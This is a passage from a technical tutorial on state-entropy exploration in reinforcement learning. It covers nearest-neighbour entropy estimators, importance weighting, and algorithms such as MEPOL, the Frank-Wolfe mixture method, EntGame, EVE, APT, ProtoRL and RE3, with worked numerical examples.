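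Berrett and colleagues cancel the leading errors by combining estimates for several values of k, some with negative weights. This method requires the density to be smoother the more variables there are. A robot's state distribution may well not be smooth enough, since walls and contact with the floor create sharp edges in it.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the nearest-neighbour estimator performed poorly on a problem with 100 variables, and fitted a normal distribution instead. MEPOL raised its score in the 200-variable grid world, but that score was the same estimate it was optimising, so the result shows that the optimiser works but not whether the estimate is accurate. A large bias can be harmless if it is about equal for the policies being compared. To check, Mutti and colleagues also computed a binned entropy over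 two variables. For the ant's horizontal position, the trained policy scored 3.67 and a random one 1.86, so the ranking did not depend on the nearest-neighbour estimate.

Redundant variables cause a less obvious error. MEPOL uses four numbers to describe the orientation of the ant's torso, which has only three degrees of freedom. The seven counted variables therefore have only six degrees of freedom, and the formula, with p = 7, gives a score that falls by about 0.4 nats each time the sample size N grows tenfold. Comparing policies on samples of equal size avoids the problem.

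### Scoring a new policy on old samples

Collecting a fresh sample after every small change to the policy would be slow. MEPOL collects one batch with the current policy and then takes several optimisation steps on it, estimating each time what entropy the changed policy would have. To do so, it gives each visited state an *importance weight*, which measures how much likelier the new policy makes the path to that state than the old policy did:

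weight = product of π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) over the steps leading to the state.

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the algorithm does not need to know them. It rescales the weights to sum to 1. If Wᵢ is the total weight of the k nearest neighbours of state i, the estimate for the new policy is

Ĥₖ(new | old) = −Σᵢ (Wᵢ/k) ln(Wᵢ/Vᵢ) + ln k − Ψ(k).

When the two policies are identical, every Wᵢ equals k/N and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

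The weights vary more as the policies diverge. Suppose the old policy drives forward or back with equal probability, and the new one drives forward with probability 0.55. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9. Before rescaling, the weights average 1, and their variance after t steps is 1.01^t − 1. That is 0.64 after 50 steps, 144 after 500, and about 153,000 after 1,200, the horizon MEPOL used on the four-room map. *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general rule that the variance of the weights equals the exponentiated Rényi divergence of order 2 between the two distributions, minus 1. In a batch of 20 long episodes, a few can carry most of the weight, so the estimate depends mostly on them.

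Mutti and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is correct on average in the limit of many samples, and they derive a formula for its variance. The formula adds three terms, each of which grows with the spread of the weights, and divides by N. It omits the covariances between the terms, which are generally not zero because all three contain the same weight, so it is better treated as a guide to what drives the variance than as an exact value. (Their printed gradient of the estimate also has a slip, with Vᵢ where differentiation gives 1. Software that differentiates the estimate automatically is unaffected.)

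Weights also cannot correct for states the old policy never visited. If it never entered the store room, the batch contains no states from that room, so a new policy's visits there add nothing to its estimated entropy.

MEPOL therefore limits how far the policy can move on one batch. It stops when the estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old state distribution to the new one passes a threshold. This divergence is another measure of how much two distributions differ. In the main experiments the threshold was 15 nats, which is very loose. A cap of 30 optimisation steps per batch and a small step size probably did more to keep the new policy close to the old one.

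### Practical checks

The first check is to recompute the score with several values of k. If two policies swap places when k changes, the data do not support a ranking. A small k makes each distance noisy, while a large k averages over regions where the density differs. Mutti and colleagues found little sensitivity to k on the car in the valley, but that problem has only two variables. *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026), which applies nearest-neighbour methods to sensor data, uses the largest of 10, N^0.4 and 2p + 6, where p is the number of conditioning variables. For 10,000 samples and 24 variables, this rule gives k = 54, whereas MEPOL used k = 4 on the humanoid.

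Identical readings are also a problem, because the logarithm of a zero distance is minus infinity. The landfill paper adds a tiny random jitter to separate them. The size of the jitter affects the score, since a distance of 0.0001 contributes −9.2 nats per variable. With seven variables, having such distances at 1 per cent of the states lowers the average by about 0.6 nats. On/off variables produce identical values by design. For the lander's two leg-contact sensors, Yang and colleagues split the sample into groups by contact state and action, estimate the entropy within each group, and add the Shannon entropy of the split.

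Samples from the same episode are not independent, although the usual theory requires independence. A robot's position at one step is close to its position at the next. When states have many variables, separate episodes rarely pass near each other, so the four nearest neighbours of a state may be the two steps before it and the two after, in which case the estimate measures speed. The two robots in the table could be driving down the same corridor at different speeds, and the faster one would score higher even if both later turned back and covered the same ground.

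One remedy is a *Theiler window*, which excludes neighbours that are too close in time. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) defines it as a minimum gap between the positions of two samples in the series. For an exploration phase, the operator could go further and accept neighbours only from other episodes. Another remedy is to thin out the sample, but this can discard most of the data. *A Kullback-Leibler divergence measure of intermittency* (2017), a study of turbulence, kept one point in 4,096, so it needed about two million measurements to obtain 512 usable ones. Young and Dunson (2019), in *Consistent Entropy Estimation for Stationary Time Series*, prove that the bias shrinks with sample size even for correlated data, provided the process is stationary and its dependence on the past fades. Episodes that always start in the charging room are not stationary,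 because the distribution of positions changes from step to step.

Which states count as neighbours depends on how distance is measured. If one variable is in millimetres and the rest are in metres, the first dominates every distance. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation fixes this, but the operator must use the same divisors for every policy. Standardising each sample separately would make the two rows of the table identical and erase the difference the score is meant to measure. Straight-line distance can also mislead, since two points on opposite sides of a wall look close even if the route between them is long, and headings of 1° and 359° look far apart. Camera images need a different distance measure, usually one based on learned features.

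Papers may also measure distance differently. *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator* (2015) gives the volume of the unit ball in p variables as 2^p when distance means the largest difference in any one variable. For seven variables that is 128, compared with 4.7 for Euclidean distance. Using one distance with the other's volume therefore shifts every score by 3.3 nats, which preserves the ranking within a paper but makes comparisons between papers invalid.

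Sensor noise can make old territory look new. Suppose the robot is parked in the charging room while a broken sensor reports one of the four rooms at random. The readings have an entropy of 1.39 nats, the maximum for four rooms, but the true state entropy is zero. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, prove a bound for such cases:

true state entropy ≥ entropy of the readings − average entropy of the noise.

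For the parked robot this gives 1.39 − 1.39 = 0, which is correct. Zamboni and colleagues use this idea to adjust the objective so that it discounts readings known to be noisy. The adjustment requires knowing how the sensor behaves, for example from its specification. A sensor can also have the opposite fault and return the same reading everywhere, in which case every policy scores zero.

An operator who has no specification can leave the robot parked for an episode and compute the score of its readings. Repeating this in several places shows whether noise is stronger in some rooms, which would draw the agent towards those rooms. The test does not detect randomness in the environment itself, such as that of the lift in the three-state example from Viteri and colleagues.

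## Algorithms for small environments and their guarantees

In a small environment, a program can list every state and count the visits to each, which removes most of the difficulty of estimating entropy. The remaining problem is to find a policy with the highest state entropy. Hazan and colleagues reduce it to a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems, each with a fixed reward, and prove how many rounds are enough. Later algorithms need fewer episodes, and one needs none if the transition probabilities are known. Entropies in this section are again in nats.

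### Concave in visits but not in actions

Entropy is a *concave* function of the state distribution. The average of two distributions has an entropy at least as high as the average of their entropies. A concave function has no peaks lower than its maximum, so an algorithm that keeps improving it can't get stuck at one.

Training, however, adjusts action probabilities, and entropy is not a concave function of them. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state example, which can be pictured as a building. The agent leaves a lobby by the left or right corridor, then turns left or right into one of three rooms, where it stays. Both corridors lead to the middle room. With γ close to 1, nearly all the weight falls on the final room, so the entropy depends almost entirely on how likely the agent is to end up in each room.

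| Policy | Left from the lobby | Left from the left corridor | Left from the right corridor | Shares of the rooms | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 |
| Average of A and B, action by action | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 1.082 |

Policies A and B both spread visits evenly across the rooms, but the policy that averages their action probabilities does not. The probability of reaching a room is the product of two action probabilities, and the product of averages generally differs from the average of the products.

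A *mixture* of policies avoids this problem. The agent picks A or B at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. The mixture's state distribution is exactly the weighted average of A's and B's state distributions, so entropy is concave in the mixture's weights.

When there are few states, a single memoryless policy can match the state distribution of the mixture, or of a policy with memory, by copying its action frequencies in each state. In an equal mixture, A makes two thirds of the visits to the left corridor and B makes one third, so the single policy turns left there with probability 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for the right corridor, and all three rooms again get equal shares.

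If the transition probabilities are known, a standard convex solver can find the best state distribution directly. Its unknowns are the shares d(s, a), which must not be negative and must satisfy, for every state s,

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) d(s′, a′),

where d₀ is the distribution of starting states, P gives the transition probabilities, and the last sum runs over all s′ and a′. The equation says that the agent can only spend time in a state if it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. The solver is no help if nobody knows P, or if there are too many states to list.

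### One round of the algorithm

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the state distribution d of the current mixture.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the gradient of the entropy, −ln d(s) − 1. The −1 is the same everywhere and doesn't affect which policy is best, so it can be dropped.
3. Find a policy that earns nearly the highest possible expected reward.
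4. Add this policy to the mixture with weight η, and multiply all the older weights by 1 − η.

This is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, or conditional gradient method, which dates from 1956. It replaces a curved objective with a linear approximation at the current point, finds the point that optimises the approximation, and moves a short way towards that point. Here the approximation has the form Σ d(s) r(s), which is the expected reward of a policy with state distribution d, so any reinforcement learning method that can maximise an ordinary reward can carry out step 3.

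Suppose that the mixture visits three states with shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the planner returns a policy with shares 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The algorithm adds it with η = 0.2:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Reward, −ln d(s) | 0.36 | 1.61 | 2.30 | |
| New policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Mixture after | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
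| Next reward | 0.54 | 1.71 | 1.43 | |

The new policy has lower entropy than the old mixture because it spends most of its time in state 3. An algorithm that switched to it completely would lower the entropy from 0.80 to 0.64, and the next rewards would send the agent away from state 3 again. Pratticò and colleagues observed this swing between regions. Adding the new policy to the mixture with a small weight raises the entropy instead. State 2 then has the highest reward, so the next policy will tend to go there.

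The straight-line approximation overstates the gain. The new policy earns an average reward of 2.04 and the old mixture earns 0.80, so the predicted rise is 0.2 × (2.04 − 0.80) = 0.25. The actual rise is 0.17. The error grows with η. In this example the best weight is about 0.41, which gives an entropy of 1.02, and larger weights give a lower entropy.

The same two averages provide a stopping test. Because entropy is concave, the mixture's entropy falls short of the maximum by at most the difference between the best available reward and the reward the mixture earns. If the planner cannot find a policy that earns noticeably more than the mixture, the mixture is close to optimal, provided the planner is good enough not to have missed one.

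### The theorem and the need for smoothing

The main theorem covers any concave objective R whose gradient is bounded by B and changes at a limited rate β. Suppose that the acceptable shortfall is ε. The planner's error must then be at most 0.1ε, the error in each state's estimated share at most 0.1ε/β, and the weight η equal to 0.1ε/β. The mixture comes within ε of the maximum after

T = (10β/ε) ln(10B/ε)

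rounds. The proof tracks the shortfall from one round to the next. Each round removes a fraction η of it, but adds back η times the errors of the planner and the estimator, and about η²β for the overshoot. With the settings above, everything left after T rounds adds up to about half of ε.

For a fixed β, the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. Entropy itself has no finite β, however. Its gradient rises without limit as d(s) approaches zero, so a tiny error in the share of a rare state can change that state's reward by any amount. The smoothing constant σ that Hazan and colleagues add inside the logarithm prevents this and gives β = 2/σ. To keep the resulting change in entropy small, σ has to be about ε/(20S) for S states. This brings the number of states back into the bound, which becomes

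T = (400S/ε²) ln(10 ln S/ε).

For the four-room building and a shortfall of 0.1 nats, the formula gives about 789,000 rounds, each with a weight of about 0.000006. A real run would use a far larger weight. The theorem shows that the method converges for any environment with finitely many states, but its constants are too conservative for choosing η or T.

### When the transitions are unknown

Hazan and colleagues also bound the number of episodes needed when the agent has to learn the environment by acting in it. With A actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

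S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)²) + S³/ε⁶.

The first term comes from planning, and the second from measuring the mixture's state distribution again in every round. There are about S/ε² rounds, and each requires estimating each state's share of that distribution to within about ε²/S. Since the error of a frequency falls with the square root of the sample size, this takes about S²/ε⁴ episodes per round. Over all rounds, that makes about S³/ε⁶ episodes, so halving ε multiplies the second term by 64.

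The planner keeps a table of how often each action in each state has led to each next state. A state counts as *known* once the agent has tried every action there at least m times. The planner then repeats the following procedure:

1. Build a model of the environment. In known states, use the recorded transition frequencies. Treat every other state as one the agent can never leave, with the maximum reward B at every step.
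2. Compute the best policy for this model. In states that are not yet known, choose the action tried least often.
3. Run the policy for a set number of episodes and add the new transitions to the table.
4. If no episode reached an unknown state, return the policy. Otherwise, start again with the enlarged table.

The maximum reward makes unfamiliar states, including the stairwell, look at least as good as anything the agent already knows. A policy that is optimal in the model therefore either rarely leaves the known states or soon reaches an unknown one. In the first case, the model is accurate for the states the policy usually visits, so the policy is nearly optimal in reality. In the second, the agent gathers missing data, which can happen at most mSA times before every state is known.

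The table records transitions, not rewards, so it stays valid when the next round changes the reward. The idea comes from the explicit explore-or-exploit algorithm of 2002. The proof's constants are again impractical. For four states, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1, a maximum reward of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, its formula sets m, the number of tries of each action in each state, at about 65 billion.

### The first experiments

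Hazan and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary and a proof of concept. The 2018 version of the paper covers MountainCar, the pendulum and a simulated ant. The 2019 conference version replaces MountainCar with a simulated humanoid. All the experiments use standard policy-learning methods instead of the planner from the proof, so the theorem does not guarantee their results.

The car and pendulum experiments trained a small neural network by policy gradient, using 400 episodes per round for the car and 200 for the pendulum. Each round started from the previous round's policy. The ant experiment used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, with 30 episodes of 5,000 steps per round. The only baseline was an agent that acted at random.

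In all three environments, the entropy of the mixture rose with the number of rounds, and the agent spread further than the random agent. Hazan and colleagues report in their conference talk that within a few rounds, entropy levelled off and the agent had visited all reachable states. The ant can't literally have visited all reachable values of its full state, because the ground plane is unbounded and each estimate could cover only a small fraction of the bins. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that, as the mixture grew, the ant reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time, averaged over 20 runs.

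The agents minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the state distribution, rather than maximising Shannon entropy. Its gradient gives each state a reward proportional to 1/d(s). A state that is ten times rarer gets ten times the reward, whereas the entropy reward would rise by only 2.3. Hazan and colleagues chose this objective because it pushes harder towards novel states. But the 2019 version adds a smoothing constant of 1/√n for n bins, which cancels much of the effect. With the pendulum's 64 bins, an unvisited bin gets only about 12 per cent more reward than one that already has an even share of the visits.

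In large environments, estimating the mixture's distribution takes a large share of the steps. Hazan and colleagues used 150,000 steps per round to train the new policy for both the ant and the humanoid. The estimate took another 100,000 steps per round for the ant and a million for the humanoid. Later papers on continuous control often compare their methods with this algorithm, and much of the theory that followed aims to reduce the number of steps the estimate requires.

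### Faster rates from a prediction game

Tiapkin and colleagues avoid estimating the distribution from scratch in every round. They describe state entropy as the value of a game between a *sampler*, which visits state-action pairs, and a *forecaster*, which assigns each pair a probability in advance. The sampler's reward for each visit is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to that pair, so it is highest for pairs with a low forecast probability. The forecast that minimises a fixed policy's average reward is the policy's own distribution, and the average reward then equals that distribution's entropy. The policy with the highest average reward against its best forecast is therefore the one with the highest entropy.

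Their algorithm, EntGame, plays this game for T episodes:

1. The forecaster predicts from the counts of all past visits, with one imaginary visit added for each pair. This keeps every probability above zero, so the entropy needs no separate smoothing.
2. The sampler plans a policy for the resulting rewards, with a bonus for pairs whose transitions are still uncertain.
3. The agent runs the policy for a single episode and adds the visits to the counts.

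The output is an equal mixture of all T policies. One episode gives little information about the distribution of the policy that produced it, but the proof requires only the average over all episodes, in which the errors of single episodes largely cancel.

Tiapkin and colleagues compare their bounds with those for Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, which they call MaxEnt, and for Cheung's 2019 algorithm, Toc-UCRL2. They also add RegEntGame, a version of EntGame that first spends some episodes learning the transitions and gives the sampler an extra reward for random actions. The table shows the formulas' values, without constants and logarithms, for their test environment, a chain with 31 states, 2 actions and a horizon H of 20.

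| Algorithm | Sufficient number of episodes | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | H⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| Toc-UCRL2 | H⁴S²A/ε² + H³S/ε³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹² |
| EntGame | H⁴S²A/ε² + HSA/ε | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹² |
| RegEntGame | H²SA/ε² + H⁸S⁴A/ε | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |

At ε = 0.01, EntGame's bound is about 10,000 times smaller than MaxEnt's. Its advantage over Toc-UCRL2 is slight until ε falls below about 0.001. RegEntGame has the best rate on paper, but on this chain its bound beats EntGame's only when ε is below about 7 × 10⁻⁹. (The paper describes its rate as holding "for ε large enough", which should be small enough.)

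The comparison is also inexact because ε refers to different quantities. MaxEnt's ε refers to the entropy of the average distribution over an episode, while the ε of the other two algorithms in the paper refers to *visitation entropy*. This is the sum of the entropies at each step and can be up to H times as large. EntGame therefore meets a stricter requirement for the same ε.

RegEntGame finds a policy with nearly maximum entropy in about H²SA/ε² episodes when ε is very small. Collecting enough data to plan well for any later reward takes at least about H³S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. An agent can therefore find an excellent exploration policy before it has the data that the task phase needs, and the operator may have to keep running the policy after its entropy has stopped rising. Nobody has proved a matching lower bound for entropy maximisation, and Tiapkin and colleagues conjecture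 that the best rate is closer to 1/ε.

They do prove a 1/ε rate for trajectory entropy, the entropy of a whole sequence of states and actions. This objective is easier because it is a sum of terms for each step, so a planner can work backwards from the end of the episode, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. But it is a poorer measure of coverage. In the lobby example, it is highest when the agent turns left or right with equal probability each time, which makes all four routes equally likely. Two of the routes end in the middle room, so the rooms get shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, with an entropy of 1.04 instead of 1.10. Trajectory entropy also includes randomness in the transitions, so it rewards the agent for choosing actions with unpredictable results.

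The experiment on the chain shows the same difference. Each action had a 10 per cent chance of moving the agent the wrong way, and Tiapkin and colleagues counted visits over 100,000 steps, or 5,000 episodes. For this test they pooled EntGame's counts over all steps of the episode, which turns its objective into Hazan and colleagues' entropy of average visits. The policy with the highest trajectory entropy behaved almost like a random one, while the policy with the highest visitation entropy covered the states most evenly.

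### Too many states to list

All these bounds grow with the number of states. The wider problem of maximising any concave function of the state-action distribution is called *concave utility reinforcement learning*. Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025), in *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithm for it with near-optimal regret and no prior knowledge of the transitions. Regret is the total shortfall over all the policies used during learning. Their method adds an exploration bonus to gradual policy updates, but it still requires finitely many states and actions.

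Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, replace the list with features. They assume that each transition probability has the form

P(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′),

where φ and ψ are known lists of features and only the matrix M is unknown. With ten features in each list, M has 100 entries, however many states there are. By comparison, a full transition table for 1,000 states and 4 actions has 4 million.

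The simpler of their algorithms runs a new batch of episodes in every round to measure the current policy's average features, and needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes. A second version runs one episode per round and reuses all the earlier ones. Because an average over old episodes would describe the old policies, this version estimates the current policy's features by working backwards through time. It predicts the features at a late step from the state one step earlier, then from the state before that, until it reaches the start of the episode. The old data remain valid because the transition probabilities are the same under every policy. This reduces the number of episodes to order 1/ε², apart from an error that arises from keeping the policies simple. Lin and colleagues obtain the same rate when only φ is known.

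These guarantees require features that describe the transitions exactly, and an operator facing an unfamiliar building is unlikely to have them. The guarantees also apply to entropy with a fixed smoothing constant. If that constant must shrink in proportion to ε divided by the number of state-action pairs to keep the smoothed entropy close to the true entropy, the bound returns to 1/ε⁴ and again grows with the number of states. The output is still a mixture of all the policies from training.

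### Computing the policy from an eigenvector

*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) presents EVE, an algorithm that produces a single policy and does not need to run it to measure its distribution. EVE maximises the long-run entropy of state-action pairs, without discounting.

EVE builds on a result about a modified objective, in which the agent earns a reward r(s, a) but pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. The parameter β now sets how much the reward counts relative to that penalty. For deterministic transitions, the solution comes from the matrix

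p(s′|s, a) π₀(a′|s′) exp(β r(s, a)),

which has a row and a column for each state-action pair. Its main left eigenvector u gives the best policy, which is proportional to π₀(a|s) u(s, a). Multiplying u by the corresponding right eigenvector v, entry by entry, gives the long-run distribution of that policy.

To maximise entropy, the reward has to be −ln of the policy's own distribution, so EVE sets r = −ln(uv). The reward then depends on the eigenvectors and the eigenvectors depend on the reward. Combining the equations removes v and leaves a single update for u. With β = 1, it is

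u(s, a) ← √[ Σ P(s′, a′|s, a) u(s′, a′) / Σ P(s, a|s⁻, a⁻) / u(s⁻, a⁻) ],

where P combines the transitions with π₀, the upper sum runs over the pairs that can follow (s, a), and the lower sum, whose terms are P divided by u, runs over the pairs (s⁻, a⁻) that can precede it. The update thus balances routes out of a state against routes into it. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that repeating it leads to a unique solution, up to scale, for any β of at least 1.

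That solution still includes the penalty for leaving π₀, so EVE makes the new policy the reference and solves the problem again. The entropy never falls from one round to the next, and the penalty is zero once the policy stops changing.

The guarantee requires three properties of the environment:

- The transitions are deterministic. This excludes a robot with slipping wheels, and also the random lift in the example from Viteri and colleagues.
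- The agent can get from any state-action pair to any other. A stairwell with no way out breaks this condition unless someone returns the robot to the start.
- Visits do not follow a fixed rhythm. A robot that has to move one cell at every step alternates between odd and even cells, which breaks the condition, but a wall that sometimes keeps it in place restores it.

EVE also needs the transition matrix, or a learned model that includes backward transitions (which state-action pairs lead to a given state). Adamczyk and colleagues note that EVE can be extended to random transitions, but this requires another loop of computation.

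Adamczyk and colleagues tested EVE on small grid worlds with four movement actions and a known transition matrix. In the main example, CliffWorld, stepping off a cliff returns the agent to the start. They compared EVE with MaxEnt and with methods that repeatedly compute the current policy's distribution, set the reward to the negative logarithm of that distribution, and train again. Those methods oscillated, so they blended each new reward with the previous one and started each round from the last value estimates. Over five runs from different starting points, EVE still reached a higher entropy in fewer iterations. Its entropy came close to the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs, which is the maximum for any distribution over those pairs.

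It cannot have reached that value exactly. A perfectly even distribution over state-action pairs requires every action to be equally likely in every state, but Adamczyk and colleagues describe EVE's policy as highly non-uniform, because the agent has to steer away from the cliff to keep exploring. The speed comparison covers only computation. Each iteration is one update of all the values from the known matrix, not a step in the environment, so the experiment does not show how much experience EVE would need if it first had to learn the transitions.

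## Algorithms for continuous control and images

A simulated humanoid has too many states to list, and its actions are real numbers, such as the force at each joint. Camera input makes the problem much larger, since an 84 by 84 colour image has 21,168 numbers. In such environments the policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action. A single network is easier to reuse for a later task than a mixture of dozens of policies.

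Researchers have trained such a network to spread its visits across states in three main ways. MEPOL adjusts the network directly to raise an entropy estimate. APT, ProtoRL and RE3 compute a reward from nearest-neighbour distances and use a standard learning algorithm to train the network on it. SEMDICE first computes a good state distribution from recorded data and then fits a policy to it. Entropies in this section are in nats.

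### MEPOL: following the gradient of the estimate

MEPOL has no intrinsic reward. Mutti and colleagues treat the nearest-neighbour estimate as a function of the network's parameters and change the parameters in the direction that raises it. For each state, the network outputs the mean of a normal distribution over actions. Training also adjusts the width of that distribution, which is the same in every state. For the simulated ant, one round of training has five steps:

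1. Run the current policy for 20 episodes of 500 steps. Record the 10,000 visited states and the actions that led to each.
2. Find each state's four nearest neighbours in the batch and the volume of the ball that reaches the fourth.
3. Change the network's parameters slightly to raise the entropy estimate. Importance weights correct for the difference between the changed policy and the one that collected the batch.
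4. Estimate how far the state distribution has moved. If it is still within the permitted distance, and the round has made fewer than 30 changes, go back to step 3.
5. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

The gradient in step 3 makes actions more likely if they led to states with a lot of empty space around them compared with the weight of their neighbours, and less likely if they led to crowded regions. The algorithm searches for neighbours only once in each round, because the batch stays the same throughout.

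The permitted distance in step 4 defines a *trust region*, the range of policies for which the old batch is still considered informative. MEPOL measures the distance by the estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence

D = (1/N) Σᵢ ln[(k/N)/Wᵢ],

where Wᵢ is again the total importance weight of state i's k nearest neighbours. It is zero if the policy has not changed. At the usual threshold of 15 nats, the weights Wᵢ would have shrunk by a factor of 3.3 million, taking their geometric mean. On MountainCar, the car in the valley, a looser threshold made learning faster.

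Mutti and colleagues compared MEPOL with Hazan and colleagues' mixture algorithm and with random action. The table gives the average entropy over eight runs.

| Environment | MEPOL | Mixture algorithm | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 4.31 | 3.36 | 1.98 |
| Ant | 3.67 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Humanoid | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

These are binned entropies over two variables, which are position and speed for the car and the two horizontal coordinates for the ant and the humanoid. For the two robots, the entropy used in training covered more variables, but still not the full state. The table therefore shows how widely the ant travelled, not how varied its postures were. If the logarithms are natural, MEPOL's score for the ant equals that of an even spread over 39 bins, compared with about 6 for random action. For the humanoid, the figures are 7 and 2.

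Mutti and colleagues provide good evidence that MEPOL beats the available implementation of the mixture algorithm, but they do not show that mixtures are a poor idea in general. They tuned the mixture algorithm's settings and gave it a learner that worked slightly better than the original one. However, they picked a new policy at every step, as the algorithm's published code does, and a mixture has the averaged state distribution of its members only if the agent picks one policy per episode. They report that picking one per episode gave worse results.

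MEPOL's main advantages are that it measures the entropy of the policy it is training and ends with one policy. It needs no environment model or density model, but it discards each batch after at most 30 updates, and it took 20 million steps to train the ant. It also needs state variables for which distance is meaningful. Because of both limitations, Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, consider it unsuitable for images. Mutti and colleagues agree that images would need a more carefully chosen distance.

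### Paying the agent for distance

The nearest-neighbour estimate can also supply a reward. If a visited state lies at distance R from its k-th nearest neighbour, its term in the estimate is p ln R plus a constant, where p is the number of variables. An agent that receives ln R for each visit therefore receives approximately the usual entropy reward, −ln d(s).

Once the agent has a reward, any standard algorithm can maximise it, including algorithms that learn from old experience. These keep a *replay buffer*, a store of recorded transitions, and train on small random batches from it. The agent can learn from the same transition many times, long after the policy that produced it has changed.

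Published methods replace ln R with other functions of R. RE3 uses ln(1 + R), which stays finite when two states coincide, and ProtoRL uses R itself. All three rewards rise with distance, but they can rank policies differently. For example, if two sampled states each lie at distance 1 from their nearest neighbour under one policy, and at distances 0.01 and 3 under another, the total reward is higher for the first policy with ln R and for the second with ln(1 + R) or R.

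| Reward | Average for distances 1 and 1 | Average for distances 0.01 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ln R | 0.00 | −1.75 |
| ln(1 + R) | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| R | 1.00 | 1.51 |

The entropy estimate strongly favours the first policy, because the second has a state in a very crowded spot. Plain distance favours the second, and ln(1 + R) gives them almost equal scores. This near-tie depends on the scale of the measurements. If all the distances were a hundred times larger, ln(1 + R) would favour the first policy by 4.62 to 3.20. So a method can be good at maximising its own reward without maximising state entropy.

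### Learning features while exploring

Distances between raw images poorly measure how much two states differ, since a slight turn of the camera changes thousands of pixels. Methods for images therefore use an *encoder*, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, its *features*, and measure distances between features.

This creates a circular problem, which *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) compares to the chicken and the egg. An encoder needs varied images to learn useful features, but the agent needs useful features to recognise new places and collect varied images. For example, an encoder trained only on the charging room might give the office and the store room nearly identical features. The robot would then earn little reward for visiting the store room after the office, so the encoder would get few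 images from which to learn the difference.

APT, short for active pre-training, trains the encoder and the policy together. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of transitions from the replay buffer.
2. Train the encoder on the batch. Make two altered copies of each image by shifting it slightly and changing its colours, then push the features of the two copies together and those of different images apart. This is *contrastive learning*.
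3. Compute each state's reward from its distances to its k nearest neighbours in the batch.
4. Use the rewards to update one network that estimates future reward and another that chooses actions.

Liu and Abbeel give the reward as

r = ln(1 + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖^m),

where z is the state's features, the zⱼ are those of its neighbours, and m is the number of features. They average over all k neighbours because it made the reward more stable, and then divide by a running average to keep rewards on a steady scale. The power m has a drastic effect. With the encoder's 15 features, a distance of 0.5 earns 0.00003 and a distance of 2 earns 10.4, before the division. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of fruit-fly behaviour that uses APT for comparison, leaves the power out.

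Taking neighbours from a random batch makes the reward noisy, especially in places the agent has just discovered. If a new room accounts for 0.1 per cent of the buffer and a batch has 512 states, a state drawn from that room has a 60 per cent chance of being the only one from the room in its batch. Its nearest neighbour is then in a different room, and its reward is very large. In other batches it has a close neighbour, and its reward is much smaller.

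Yarats and colleagues' ProtoRL reduces this noise with 512 *prototypes*, reference points learned along with the encoder. For each image, the network predicts which prototypes will match the next image. A balancing step assigns each prototype an equal share of the batch, which stops the prototypes from clustering around the most common images. The algorithm then draws the same number of stored states near each prototype and keeps them in a queue of 2,048. The reward is the distance from the new state's features to its k-th nearest neighbour in this queue. Rare states therefore have more neighbours in the queue than in a random batch, and Yarats and colleagues measured steadier entropy estimates as a result.

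They also report that ProtoRL reached a higher binned state entropy than APT and a curiosity-based method. However, they computed this entropy from the states in the replay buffer, so it describes the data collected over the whole phase rather than the final policy.

RE3 (Seo, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*) avoids the circular problem by not training the encoder. It passes each image through a convolutional network, a standard type for images, whose random weights never change. Even without training, the structure of such a network preserves some similarity between images. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the images with the closest random features showed similar poses. Because the features never change, the algorithm can store them with each transition and search the whole buffer for neighbours without encoding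 old images again.

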